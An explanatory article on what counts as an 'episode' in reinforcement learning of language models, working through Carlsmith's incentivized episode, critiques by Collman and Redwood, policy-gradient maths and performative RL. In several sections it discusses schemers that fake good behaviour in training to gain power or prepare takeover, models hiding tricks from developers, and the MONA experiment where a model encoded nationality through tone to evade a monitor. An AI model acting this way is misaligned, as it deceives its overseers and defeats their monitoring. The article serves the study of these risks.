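# The Incentivized Episode and the Task-Defined Episode in Language-Model Reinforcement Learning

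## Reinforcement learning on language models and the two meanings of "episode"

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at following instructions, solving mathematics problems or repairing software. Engineers divide this training into units called episodes, such as one game of chess, one conversation with a user or one programming task.

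Writers on AI safety also use "episode" to mean the period after an action during which its consequences can still affect how training changes the model. The two kinds of episode often coincide but can differ, and much of the argument over whether training could produce deceptive models depends on which one a writer has in mind.

### One training step

A step begins with a prompt, such as the description of a software bug. The model responds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it has tools, it also runs commands, reads the output and continues. A run from the prompt to the final reward is a *rollout*. The model samples its tokens from a probability distribution, so the same prompt gives a different rollout each time, and the training software usually collects several. Rollouts from the same prompt form a *group* and are called *siblings*.

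A grader then gives each rollout a reward. The grader may be a second network trained on human preferences, or a program that runs tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Finally, the training software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the token sequences in well-rewarded rollouts more likely. All the rollouts used for one such change make up a *batch*. In the coding-agent runs in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), each of the 80 steps drew 16 tasks and sampled every task 8 times, for a batch of 128 rollouts. The paper lists an "episode budget" of 80 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens, using "episode" in the engineers' sense of one attempt at one task.

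The model under training is called the *policy*, because it assigns a probability to every possible next action given what has happened so far. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the standard methods, most of which elaborate on an old algorithm called REINFORCE. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

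Here θ is the weights, π is the policy, and J is the policy's average reward. The action at step t is a_t (for a language model, usually a token), and s_t is everything before it. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes a_t more likely. The bracket in front determines how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. E is an average over rollouts, which training estimates from the batch.

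G_t is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from step t onwards. Reinforcement learning in other fields often discounts distant rewards. Lambert explains that language-model training normally does not, because the goal is to improve the whole completion. If the only reward comes at the end, G_t equals that reward for every token in the rollout. The term b is the *baseline*, a reference value subtracted from the return to reduce noise. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action. The return minus the baseline is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

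Suppose two of eight rollouts from the same prompt pass the tests. If the baseline is the group's average reward, 0.25, each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes every token in the two passing rollouts more likely, including those in false starts.

Proximal Policy Optimization, the method behind many early chatbots, trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward at each token, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages. *Critic-free* methods save the memory a second network would need and typically give every token in a rollout the same advantage. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts from the same prompt.

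Time enters the formula mainly through G_t. Whoever sets up the training decides which later rewards count towards an action's return, and the mathematics doesn't require the sum to stop when a task, a conversation or a working day ends.

### Two definitions

*Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, distinguishes the two meanings of "episode". The *incentivized episode* begins when a model acts and extends only as far as the consequences that training actively punishes the model for ignoring. These are the consequences that can affect the gradient applied to the action. If the model ignored everything that happened later, no gradient would directly push it to stop.

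In Carlsmith's example, a training run starts on January 1, 2023 and ends on July 1. No update in that run can respond to anything that happens after July 1, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months, or at most a few weeks for an action the model takes in June. It may be much shorter. If a reward arrives ten minutes after an action and no later event changes the update for that action, the incentivized episode lasts about ten minutes.

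The definition requires a consequence to happen first and then causally affect the gradient. A human supervisor with good foresight, however, could reward a decision today because it will probably have good results next year, and the update would look much like one made a year later, after the results were known. Carlsmith excludes this kind of foresight. Here, the gradient depends on the supervisor's existing forecast and would be the same if the forecast turned out wrong.

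He calls the other concept the *intuitive episode*, or more plainly, the *task-defined episode*. It is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's exchange with a user, that developers call an episode and reward at its end. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and calling a unit an episode doesn't change the gradients.

The two kinds of episode tend to coincide because developers often give the reward at the end of the task, reset the environment before the next one, and choose tasks in which actions have no obvious way of affecting later tasks. Someone has to check whether these conditions hold in each particular set-up. Carlsmith gives an example of a badly chosen unit from ordinary text prediction, in which the prediction of a single token is called an episode. As he understands the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, training also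 favors computation at one position in a text that helps with later tokens. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this choice of unit that pretraining never pushes a language model to look beyond the next token.

Carlsmith repeatedly warned readers not to confuse the two concepts. His report uses "episode" for the incentivized kind, while most people use the word for something closer to the task-defined kind. A reader who switches between the two meanings can easily conclude, mistakenly, that training rewards only short-term behavior because the tasks are short. He advised examining how gradients flow in a given training process, which a surface description may not reveal. He also conceded that his definition was rough, and critics have since disputed it.

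### One ticket, several spans

For coding agents, the incentivized episode and the task-defined episode can be very different. If a company trains an agent on tickets, the bug reports and feature requests that software teams work through, the obvious task-defined episode is one ticket.

A large ticket may involve more text than the agent can usefully hold in its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Recent systems therefore let the agent replace its history with a summary and continue. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to decide when to do this. Each summary rewrites the context, so the software splits the rollout into segments at those points. The final patch either passes or fails a test suite, and all the segments share the resulting advantage. The wording of an early summary can therefore get credit for a success that comes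 two contexts later. The agent was rewarded only for passing the tests, with no extra reward for good summaries. This stage of training raised its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, from 32.2% to 39.6%.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a commercial product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, chains several generations together with summaries and applies the final reward to every token in the chain, so summaries that lose critical information become less likely. In both systems, the incentivized episode is longer than one context window.

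The ticket can also be the wrong unit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety nonprofit, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, and points out that this set need not match a transcript. If the company also trains its agent to check each finished patch for mistakes and rewards that review separately, the review is its own episode under Redwood's definition, even though it belongs to the same ticket. If five agents each build one part of a program and the grader scores only whether the whole program works, their five transcripts share one reward and so form a single episode.

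Software also stays in use after the ticket closes, and the customer cares how it performs then. A patch may pass every test and then fail under heavy traffic three months later. In training, the agent typically works on a copy of the code in a sealed container and the update follows soon after the tests, so the failure never happens and the gradient doesn't reflect those three months.

### What depends on the length

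Carlsmith uses the concept of the incentivized episode to define a *schemer*. He starts with a broader class of models that understand how their training works and deliberately try to score well in it, then divides them by motive. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants reward on its current incentivized episode for its own sake. A schemer performs well in training to gain power, for itself or for other AI systems, in service of a *beyond-episode goal*, which is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode ends. In the most common version, the model expects that low reward would lead training to change its goals, so it performs well until it can pursue them freely. Researchers at OpenAI still distinguish between valuing a grader's approval for its own sake and pursuing it to protect some other objective.

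To be a schemer, a model must have a beyond-episode goal, understand its situation, and believe that getting reward now will help it gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with ordinary methods. He described this figure as a gut estimate.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker and a schemer can behave identically in training but would respond differently to more distant opportunities. Suppose that no AI system could seize control from humans for at least six months. A reward-on-the-episode seeker whose episode is shorter than that gains nothing by helping to prepare the takeover, and it has a reason to report another system's plot if doing so would earn it reward. A schemer may be working towards the takeover from the start. The reassurance about the reward-on-the-episode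 seeker depends entirely on its episode being short. Developers have no grounds for that reassurance if they believe the episode is a single ticket completed in an afternoon but the reward actually depends on a year of work.

An observer who is wrong about the length of the incentivized episode will also misread the agent's motive and wrongly predict the effect of more training. Suppose an agent loses some reward on one ticket because it spends effort writing notes that help with the next. If each ticket is its own incentivized episode, the notes lower the agent's reward in the first episode, and training does not credit them for the benefit in the second. Writing them is then some evidence of a beyond-episode goal, and one would expect more training to reduce the behavior. If the two tickets share a reward, training may favor writing the notes. The agent could then be an ordinary reward-on-the-episode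 seeker, and more training of the same kind would strengthen the habit.

The opposite mistake is to think the span is longer than it is. Developers might assume that training rewards an agent for the success of a month-long project, when each ticket has its own separate reward. They would then not find it odd if the agent cared about the whole month. By Carlsmith's definition, that agent already has one of the ingredients of scheming, and the ticket rewards alone do not explain why it cares about the whole month.

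Some proposed safety tests also depend on the episode's length. In what Carlsmith calls an honest test, developers give the model a real chance to gain reward by misbehaving and truthfully tell it so. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept, because it does not care what the developers do after the episode, but a schemer may decline and wait for something better. If the model's reward also depends on later tasks that it would lose by misbehaving, a reward-on-the-episode seeker has a reason to decline too, and the developers learn less from its refusal than they suppose.

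Redwood raises the related question of how long the model itself thinks its episode is. A model that receives its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone first. A model that regards its whole deployment as one episode has far more actions available, and a takeover is a more plausible way for it to get high reward.

### Long-term goals from short-term rewards

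Training directly rewards only what happens within the incentivized episode, but a model can still learn goals that extend beyond it. Carlsmith imagines a model that training rewards for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If collecting coins now never reduces how many it can have later, both goals produce the same behavior and earn the same reward, so the gradient does not directly favor the short-term goal. A long-term goal that somewhat reduces reward might also survive, because training does not remove every imperfection. Carlsmith compares training to evolution, which has never selected creatures for the effects of their actions a trillion years ahead, yet has produced some people who care about the very distant future.

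Training can even favor the longer-term goal. The goal of getting as many coins as possible may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with a time limit, and might leave it with more capacity for finding coins. Developers may also want the model to have a long-term goal, and reward it each day for decisions that look good for the company's profits over many years. If the judges are good enough, the model that gets the most daily reward could be one that really has those profits as its goal. Carlsmith still counts such goals as beyond-episode, because the profits arrive too late to influence any gradient.

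Training penalizes a long-term goal when it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. Developers can look for such cases by building tasks in which taking a coin now means getting fewer coins next week, and rewarding only the coin taken now. Carlsmith warns that this may stop working once a model understands its training, since a schemer would take the coin and keep its goal. He also thinks that beyond-episode goals are more likely in models trained on long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year, and lists training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

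## Arguments over how to define the incentivized episode

Carlsmith describes the incentivized episode as the time over which an action's consequences can causally affect the gradient. He also describes it as the time beyond which, by definition, training does not directly pressure a model to care about consequences. The two descriptions usually give the same span of time, but they differ when caring about the distant future helps a model score well today. Most of the dispute over the concept concerns those cases.

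### Long-term goals that earn more reward now

In the coin example, suppose models with the ten-minute goal and the unlimited goal each collect 100 coins in ten minutes, and training settles on the unlimited goal only because it is simpler. A model could ignore everything after ten minutes and still collect 100 coins, so Carlsmith denies that training directly pressures it to look further ahead. If the model with the ten-minute goal collects only 95 coins, he concedes that "directly pressures" is the more natural description.

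Carlsmith makes the same concession about the company whose judges reward daily decisions for their likely effect on long-term profit. He thinks long-term profit might even count as the goal the company specified, although the company gives the reward before any of that profit arrives. He still calls both goals beyond-episode, but admits that a precise definition might be tricky and leaves that to others.

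Training of this kind may become common. Carlsmith points out that a company wanting a model to maximize profit over a year doesn't have time for many year-long trials. One obvious substitute is to reward early steps that look promising.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The company's judges are forecasting, and Carlsmith's definition excludes forecasts because it counts only causal influence. The hardest case for this definition is a supervisor who always predicts correctly how many coins an action will bring in. The update is then identical to one made after someone has counted the coins. Carlsmith grants that it would be plausible to say the episode is equally long in both cases, but he keeps the restriction to causal influence.

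Carlsmith offers little argument for the restriction beyond the philosophical trouble of information that seems to travel back in time, but there is also a practical case for it. Ordinary safety training already relies on forecasts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a lab wants its chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. If a grader's foresight counted, a two-minute conversation could have a ten-year episode, and a more farsighted grader would make it longer. Carlsmith wants people to be able to find an episode's length by inspecting the training process, and they could not do so if the length depended on the grader's foresight.

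Experiments also suggest that forecasts and outcomes can train different behavior. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the predicting supervisor into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a_i, in state s_i, that maximizes the present reward plus the expected rewards still to come:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

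Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. MONA replaces the whole sum with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The overseer must not base that estimate on what the action actually led to.

An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent choosing an action under ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every later state and reward, but under MONA it has one only over the current state and the two parts of the current reward. This closely matches Carlsmith's boundary, because the agent gains nothing from what happens after the overseer's judgment, even though the overseer may be thinking years ahead.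 The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

In one of their tests, a language model judged loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also reached the rewriting step, and the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the rewriting step received only the monitor's score, and nationality had no effect on the decisions.

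The researchers then gave the rewrite to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval, in place of a rater's judgment of whether the rewrite looked useful. The hidden signal came back. Both kinds of approval were meant to reflect the rewrite's usefulness for a later decision, but only the second depended on a decision that had been made. On Carlsmith's definition, the second arrangement extends the rewrite's incentivized episode to include the frozen model's decision. The experiment shows that basing approval on a forecast rather than an outcome can change what a model learns, even when both concern the same future event. It covers only one kind of cheating over two steps, so it can't show that forecasts are generally safer.

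### Collman's objection

Carlsmith also posted his discussion of the two concepts on LessWrong, an online forum, where Joe Collman commented that the idea of an incentivized episode was confused. Collman objected to the words "by definition". A definition can specify which events do the incentivizing but not what they incentivize, because that depends on which goals happen to produce high reward. Collman therefore proposed the name "incentivizing episode". Events in the episode cause the updates, and one would expect the updates to encourage caring about the episode, but they may also encourage other things.

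In his main example, which involves no forecast of events, researchers have excellent tools for reading a network's internal workings. They find the patterns that amount to caring about what happens after some time t, and reward the model whenever those patterns appear. They give the reward immediately, and nothing that happens after t affects any gradient. On Carlsmith's definition, this training does not directly pressure the model to care about events after t, even though the researchers designed it to do that. Collman called a definition with this result misleading at best, and said he would call it broken.

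He acknowledged that the example is contrived, but he thought similar effects could arise unplanned and be harder to notice. Training can strengthen anything that goes with high reward in the episode, no matter when its object occurs. In his view, whether the effect looks direct mostly reflects what is obvious to us. He compared it to keeping a number x small, which also keeps x² small, no matter which of the two one adjusts.

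Collman also distinguished between training that constrains a model to have a beyond-episode goal and training that only puts pressure on it to have one. Training constrains the model if high performance is impossible without such a goal, which he expected to be rare. It puts pressure on the model if high performance merely makes such a goal more likely, which he expected to be less rare. He was unsure how often training would actively favor beyond-episode goals over goals confined to the episode, for reasons other than their being simpler or more common. He also acknowledged that his point might matter little in practice if it only moved Carlsmith from thinking something impossible to thinking it rare.

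As of September 2025 this was still the only comment on the post, so neither Carlsmith nor anyone else had answered it there.

### Which of Carlsmith's conclusions survive

In the passage that Collman singled out, Carlsmith gives two reasons to doubt that beyond-episode goals will arise naturally. One is that, by definition, the gradients do not directly pressure a model to have them. This argument fails because the definition guarantees at most that events after the episode do not influence the gradient. Training can still directly pressure a model towards a longer-term goal that earns more reward, as Carlsmith had conceded a few pages earlier.

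Carlsmith's other reason is that training penalizes long-term goals that reduce reward within the episode. This reason does not depend on how the episode is defined, so Collman's argument does not affect it. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve it within the next century. The model may be right that the letter makes an eventual solution more likely, but it still scores badly, and training discourages whatever produced the letter.

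However, the penalty applies only when the two goals conflict, and *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a follow-up to Redwood's work on reward-seeking, suggests that they don't conflict often. In one example of a conflict, a model performs a task and, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly confessing how it did so. A model that also wants reward in future episodes may hide a trick so that developers don't remove the opportunity to use it, and so lose the reward for confessing. When episodes don't affect each other in this way, a model that wants reward beyond the current episode may lose little or no reward. According to the essay, current training mostly lacks these pressures, but they are likely to grow as developers train several models together.

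Carlsmith's upper limit on the episode, the end of the training run, also still holds. Collman accepted this limit and, for simplicity, treated the whole run as the episode. Any claim that the episode is shorter, such as ten minutes or one ticket, is a factual claim about a particular training process. Carlsmith's warning that nobody can assume in advance what the incentivized episode is supports this view.

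Collman goes too far in treating directness as mostly a matter of what is obvious to us. Keeping x small guarantees that x² is small, but high reward today doesn't guarantee any particular outcome next year. Suppose a judge rewards decisions that usually lead to profit, and the market then changes so that the same decisions lead to losses. Training on the eventual profits will start to discourage those decisions, while training on the judge's scores will keep encouraging them until someone corrects the judge. The causal boundary marks how far ahead actual outcomes can correct the training signal, which is worth knowing even though it doesn't reveal the model's goals.

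### Counting actions instead of time

Redwood Research's essay, by Alex Mallen, defines the incentivized episode as the set of actions that share reward, without mentioning pressure. The follow-up essay similarly describes on-episode reward as the reward that reinforces the current action. Both definitions specify what does the incentivizing, so Collman's objection barely applies to them.

Mallen also measures an episode by the number of actions it contains, while Carlsmith measures it in calendar time. If an agent sends one email and receives its reward when the reply arrives a month later, the episode lasts a month by Carlsmith's measure but may contain a single action by Mallen's. If a thousand agents work side by side for an hour and share one score, the episode is short by Carlsmith's measure but very large by Mallen's.

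Analyzing individual actions shows more clearly which parts of a model's work serve the same goal. Mallen defines an action's "terminal allies" as the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing. For a reward-on-the-episode seeker, these are all the actions in its episode. Mallen contrasts this with a *return-on-the-action seeker*, which cares only about the reward credited to the current action, so that action's only terminal ally is itself. When a language model receives one reward at the end, with no discounting, the two seekers behave identically because every action gets the same credit.

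The definition is harder to apply when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose an agent receives one reward after writing tests and another after writing code. In the usual formula, the return for the tests includes both rewards, while the return for the code includes only the second, so it is unclear whether the tests and the code "share" reward. Mallen recognizes that "reward on the episode" has no clear meaning in such cases. Making the idea precise requires working out which rewards multiply which gradients.

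### A five-year plan with a reward today

Suppose a company asks a model for a five-year business plan. The model writes it on Monday morning, an experienced investor scores it that afternoon, and the training software updates the weights overnight. Any profits arrive over the next five years.

By Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode lasts a few hours, until the investor settles on a score. A model that cares about the company's profits in year five has a beyond-episode goal, even if that concern is why its plans are so good. Collman accepts that only Monday's events create the incentive, but adds that training on the score may still make the model care about year five, and may do so strongly if that concern reliably leads to plans that investors like. Mallen defines the episode as all the work that shares the investor's score. If the model researched the market in one transcript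 and drafted the plan in another, and the score applies to both, they form one episode. If a second grader separately rewards the model for listing the plan's weaknesses, that list is a separate episode.

The three agree that the company's profits do not affect the gradient, so a recession in year three could ruin the company without changing the model's weights. They also agree that the investor's opinion does affect the gradient, so a persuasive bad plan can receive as much reward as a sound one.

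Now suppose the company waits a year and scores the plan by its first-year revenue. Under Carlsmith's definition, the episode grows from a few hours to a year. Under Mallen's, it stays the same, because the same transcripts share one reward. Carlsmith's measure is more useful for judging whether a takeover could produce results before the reward arrives. Judging whether the model could carry one out also requires knowing how many actions it can take.

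A third arrangement would be to score the plan on Monday and revise the score a year later. Carlsmith warns against such retrospective editing because it could inadvertently extend the episode. He also worries about a model that wants to make sure nobody ever changes its recorded reward. Such a model would have a reason to keep power indefinitely, however short its original task was.

Once the company has described its set-up, a definition can settle which consequences reach the gradient, but not what the model comes to want. Carlsmith argues that a model interested only in today's score could, with a competent enough supervisor, write plans that actually make a billion dollars. Its plans might be indistinguishable from those of a model that wants the profits. Other long-term goals could also fit the same scores. A judge may correctly predict that a company will probably do well in three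 years but miss the harm it will do to other people on the way, so the score may not distinguish a model that would avoid the harm from one that wouldn't.

The model may not learn to measure time in the units used in the definition. Carlsmith suggests that it might instead count tokens, clicks or simulation steps, and it is unclear how a habit of finishing within 100 clicks would translate into days once the model acts in the wider world. He thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that MONA removes the incentive to cheat over several steps but does not guarantee that the model won't.

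Writers who agree on the definition still have to estimate whether a model will seek reward beyond the episode. For near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* tentatively assigns 55% to those that want it only within the episode and 45% to those that look beyond it. The 45% includes 25 percentage points for models that would hide this in training to protect their goals. These figures depend on guesses about whether a model identifies with a single run or with every copy of its weights, and about how often its training episodes will affect one another.

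## Which rewards reach which actions in the policy gradient

In the policy-gradient formula, an action gets direct credit for a consequence only if that consequence changes a reward that multiplies the action's gradient. In the standard methods, a reward multiplies only the gradients of actions in its own rollout.

### How the derivation sets the boundary

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in the company's Spinning Up course, starts from the probability of a whole rollout τ:

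$$P_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here ρ₀ is the probability of starting in state s₀, and the last factor is the probability that the environment moves to a given next state after the action. For a coding agent, the starting state is the prompt and the files it finds, and the environment's response includes the output of the commands it runs.

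Training tries to raise the average of the total reward R(τ). The calculus identity ∇P = P∇log P turns the gradient of this average into the average of R(τ) times ∇log P(τ), which software can estimate from sampled rollouts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta\log\rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

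The derivation then sets the first and last terms to zero, on the assumption that the environment does not depend on the model's weights. Only the gradients of the model's own actions remain. For a batch of N rollouts, numbered by i, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\big(G_{i,t}-b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The return G and the action a always have the same rollout index i, so the return from rollout 7 never multiplies the gradient of an action in rollout 6. (GRPO's baseline b includes rewards from other rollouts in the same group, which matters if rollouts can affect one another.) OpenAI's sample code implements the episode boundary in a few lines. When the environment signals the end of an episode, the program adds up the rewards since the last reset, assigns the total to every action since then, and empties the list of rewards.

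Leaving out the products between different rollouts usually costs nothing. The probabilities of all possible actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=0$$

A number that does not depend on an action contributes nothing on average when it multiplies the gradient of that action's log-probability. Engineers can therefore subtract a baseline and ignore rewards that arrived before the action. For an action in rollout 6, they can also ignore the reward in rollout 7 if rollout 6 has no effect on rollout 7. If the action does change that reward, the product of the reward and the action's gradient would not average to zero. The formula omits this product, so the action receives no credit for its effect on rollout 7.

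### The daily dilemma

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that faces the same choice every day. It can take 1 unit of reward for itself (defecting) or give 10 units to the next day's agent (cooperating). The designers call each day an episode, and the question is whether training pushes the agent to cooperate.

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates, and let c be 1 on a day when it does and 0 on a day when it doesn't. The reward on day d is

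$$r_d = (1-c_d) + 10\,c_{d-1}$$

The average reward is (1 − p) + 10p, or 1 + 9p. An agent that always defects gets 1 a day, and one that always cooperates gets 10.

Suppose each day is its own rollout. The agent receives the extra 1 only when it defects, with probability 1 − p. The gradient of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p) times dp/dθ, so this part of the reward contributes −1 times dp/dθ. The inherited 10 was already fixed when the agent chose, so it contributes nothing on average. The expected gradient is

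$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = -1\cdot\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

Training lowers p, even though average reward rises with p. If training continues long enough, the agent ends up earning a tenth of what it could. Cooperating today does affect training by raising tomorrow's reward, but that reward multiplies the gradient of tomorrow's choice, which may well be to defect.

Now suppose the software joins two days into one rollout and adds up the rewards from both. Cooperating on day one costs 1 and brings 10 on day two, so the day-one choice contributes +9. Cooperating on day two also costs 1, but the gift arrives on day three, in another rollout, so the day-two choice contributes −1:

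$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = (10-1)\frac{dp}{d\theta} - 1\cdot\frac{dp}{d\theta} = +8\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

Training now raises p, although the choices and daily rewards are the same as before. Only the point at which the software stops adding up rewards has changed. The incentivized episode for the day-one choice now extends into day two, while the one for the day-two choice ends on the night of day two.

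For a rollout of n days, the gradient is (9n − 10) dp/dθ. The coefficient per day is −1 for one day, 4 for two and 8 for ten, and it approaches 9 as the rollout grows. The last day always favors defection, but it counts for less in a longer rollout. With two days, the agent gives up 1 for each of two gifts and gets credit for only one gift, so training favors cooperation only if a gift is worth more than 2.

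### When the agent can see which day it is

The two effects combine into +8 because the agent has the same probability of cooperating on both days. If the prompt tells the agent which day it is, the agent can learn a separate probability for each:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = 9\,\frac{dp_1}{d\theta} - 1\cdot\frac{dp_2}{d\theta}$$

Training can then produce an agent that cooperates on day one and defects on day two, which earns 11 units every two days, or 5.5 a day. An agent that cannot tell the days apart would learn to cooperate on both and earn 10 a day, so the extra information makes the trained agent worse off. In a neural network, the probabilities of cooperating on each day depend on shared weights, so a strong push towards cooperation on day one may also make cooperation more likely on day two, at least for a while.

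*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that can see how much time they have left. In one of its problems, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap brings a penalty of 1. The best plan is to jump on the last step, so that no penalties follow. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn to do this, but one that doesn't can do no better than stay put, unless the episode lasts only one step.

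A simulated one-legged robot rewarded largely for moving forward behaved similarly. When it could see the time remaining in a 300-step episode, it learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward at the end. The fall would soon have ended the run, but rewards after the time limit didn't count. A coding agent that knows it has used 79 of its 80 tool calls is in a comparable position. If it can leave something useful for a later task, it has the least reason to do so at the end.

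### Partial and total derivatives

In the one-day version, training lowers the average reward that it seems designed to raise. The explanation lies in what the gradient holds fixed. Let θ be today's weights and φ the weights of the agent that acted yesterday. Today's expected reward is

$$J(\theta,\varphi) = 1 - p(\theta) + 10\,p(\varphi)$$

The policy gradient is the partial derivative with respect to θ. It treats yesterday's agent as a fact about the environment, and it equals −1 times dp/dθ. If the same policy acts every day, however, changing θ also changes φ. The total derivative includes both effects:

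$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\theta) = -\frac{dp}{d\theta} + 10\,\frac{dp}{d\theta} = +9\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

The missing 10 comes from the starting-state term that the derivation set to zero. An agent that cooperates more often starts more of its days with a gift, so the distribution of starting states does depend on the weights.

A branch of the field called performative reinforcement learning studies policies that change their own environment. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, use a bank as an example. The bank approves or rejects loan applicants by credit score, and its approval rate gradually shifts the average score of the population. A lending rule that is best for today's applicants can differ from the rule that is best once the population has responded. They proved that the full gradient is

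$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t A_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)+\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where A is the advantage and γ the discount. The formula keeps the usual policy term and adds the effects of the weights on the environment's moves and on the rewards. In the daily dilemma, one can treat the inherited gift as part of a reward function that depends on the policy. The last term then supplies the missing +10.

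Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe two kinds of policy that the two gradients can lead to. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment it has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would earn more after the environment had adjusted. In the daily dilemma, always cooperating is optimal, but always defecting is stable because an agent whose predecessor defected still does best today by defecting. They note that earlier methods in the field repeatedly retrained the policy against a fixed environment, and so aimed for stability.

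The difference also shows up in experiments. In a gridworld, a simple test environment made of squares, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while a method that repeatedly retrained against a fixed environment stayed near 0.

Ordinary language-model training is unlikely to compute the total derivative by accident, because doing so requires estimating how the environment responds to a change in the weights. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) studies people who alter their own data in response to a policy. It splits the gradient in the same way and notes that earlier methods for estimating the response fail when the policy has many parameters, and language models have billions.

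Chen and Huang estimate the gradient without modelling the response. They change the policy slightly, measure how well the changed versions do in the environments they produce, and calculate the gradient from the difference. A developer could do something similar without meaning to. If a company trains several agents on one-day rollouts and keeps whichever has the highest average reward over a month, the choice among agents favors cooperation even though each gradient update favors defection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports that an added layer of selection had this effect on small learners in a similar dilemma. A claim that training ignores what happens after the rollout ends therefore applies to the gradient updates, but may not apply to the other ways developers choose a model.

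### Whether lucky days reinforce cooperation

Carlsmith was not sure that the one-day agent would learn to defect. In a footnote, he imagines an agent that starts with even odds of having inherited a gift, and so expects 5 units if it cooperates and 6 if it defects. When it has inherited the gift, it gets far more than it expected, and training strengthens whatever it did. Cooperative policies inherit the gift more often, so he asks whether training might end up reinforcing cooperation.

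Take p = 0.5 and use the average reward, 5.5, as the baseline. Four equally likely cases are possible.

| Inherited gift | Today's choice | Reward | Advantage | Update, in units of dp/dθ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Cooperate | 10 | +4.5 | +9 |
| Yes | Defect | 11 | +5.5 | −11 |
| No | Cooperate | 0 | −5.5 | −11 |
| No | Defect | 1 | −4.5 | +9 |

Carlsmith is right that training strongly reinforces cooperating on a lucky day. But it reinforces defecting on a lucky day slightly more, and at p = 0.5 the agent is equally likely to do either. On an unlucky day, training discourages whatever the agent did, and discourages cooperation slightly more. The four updates average −1, the same as before.

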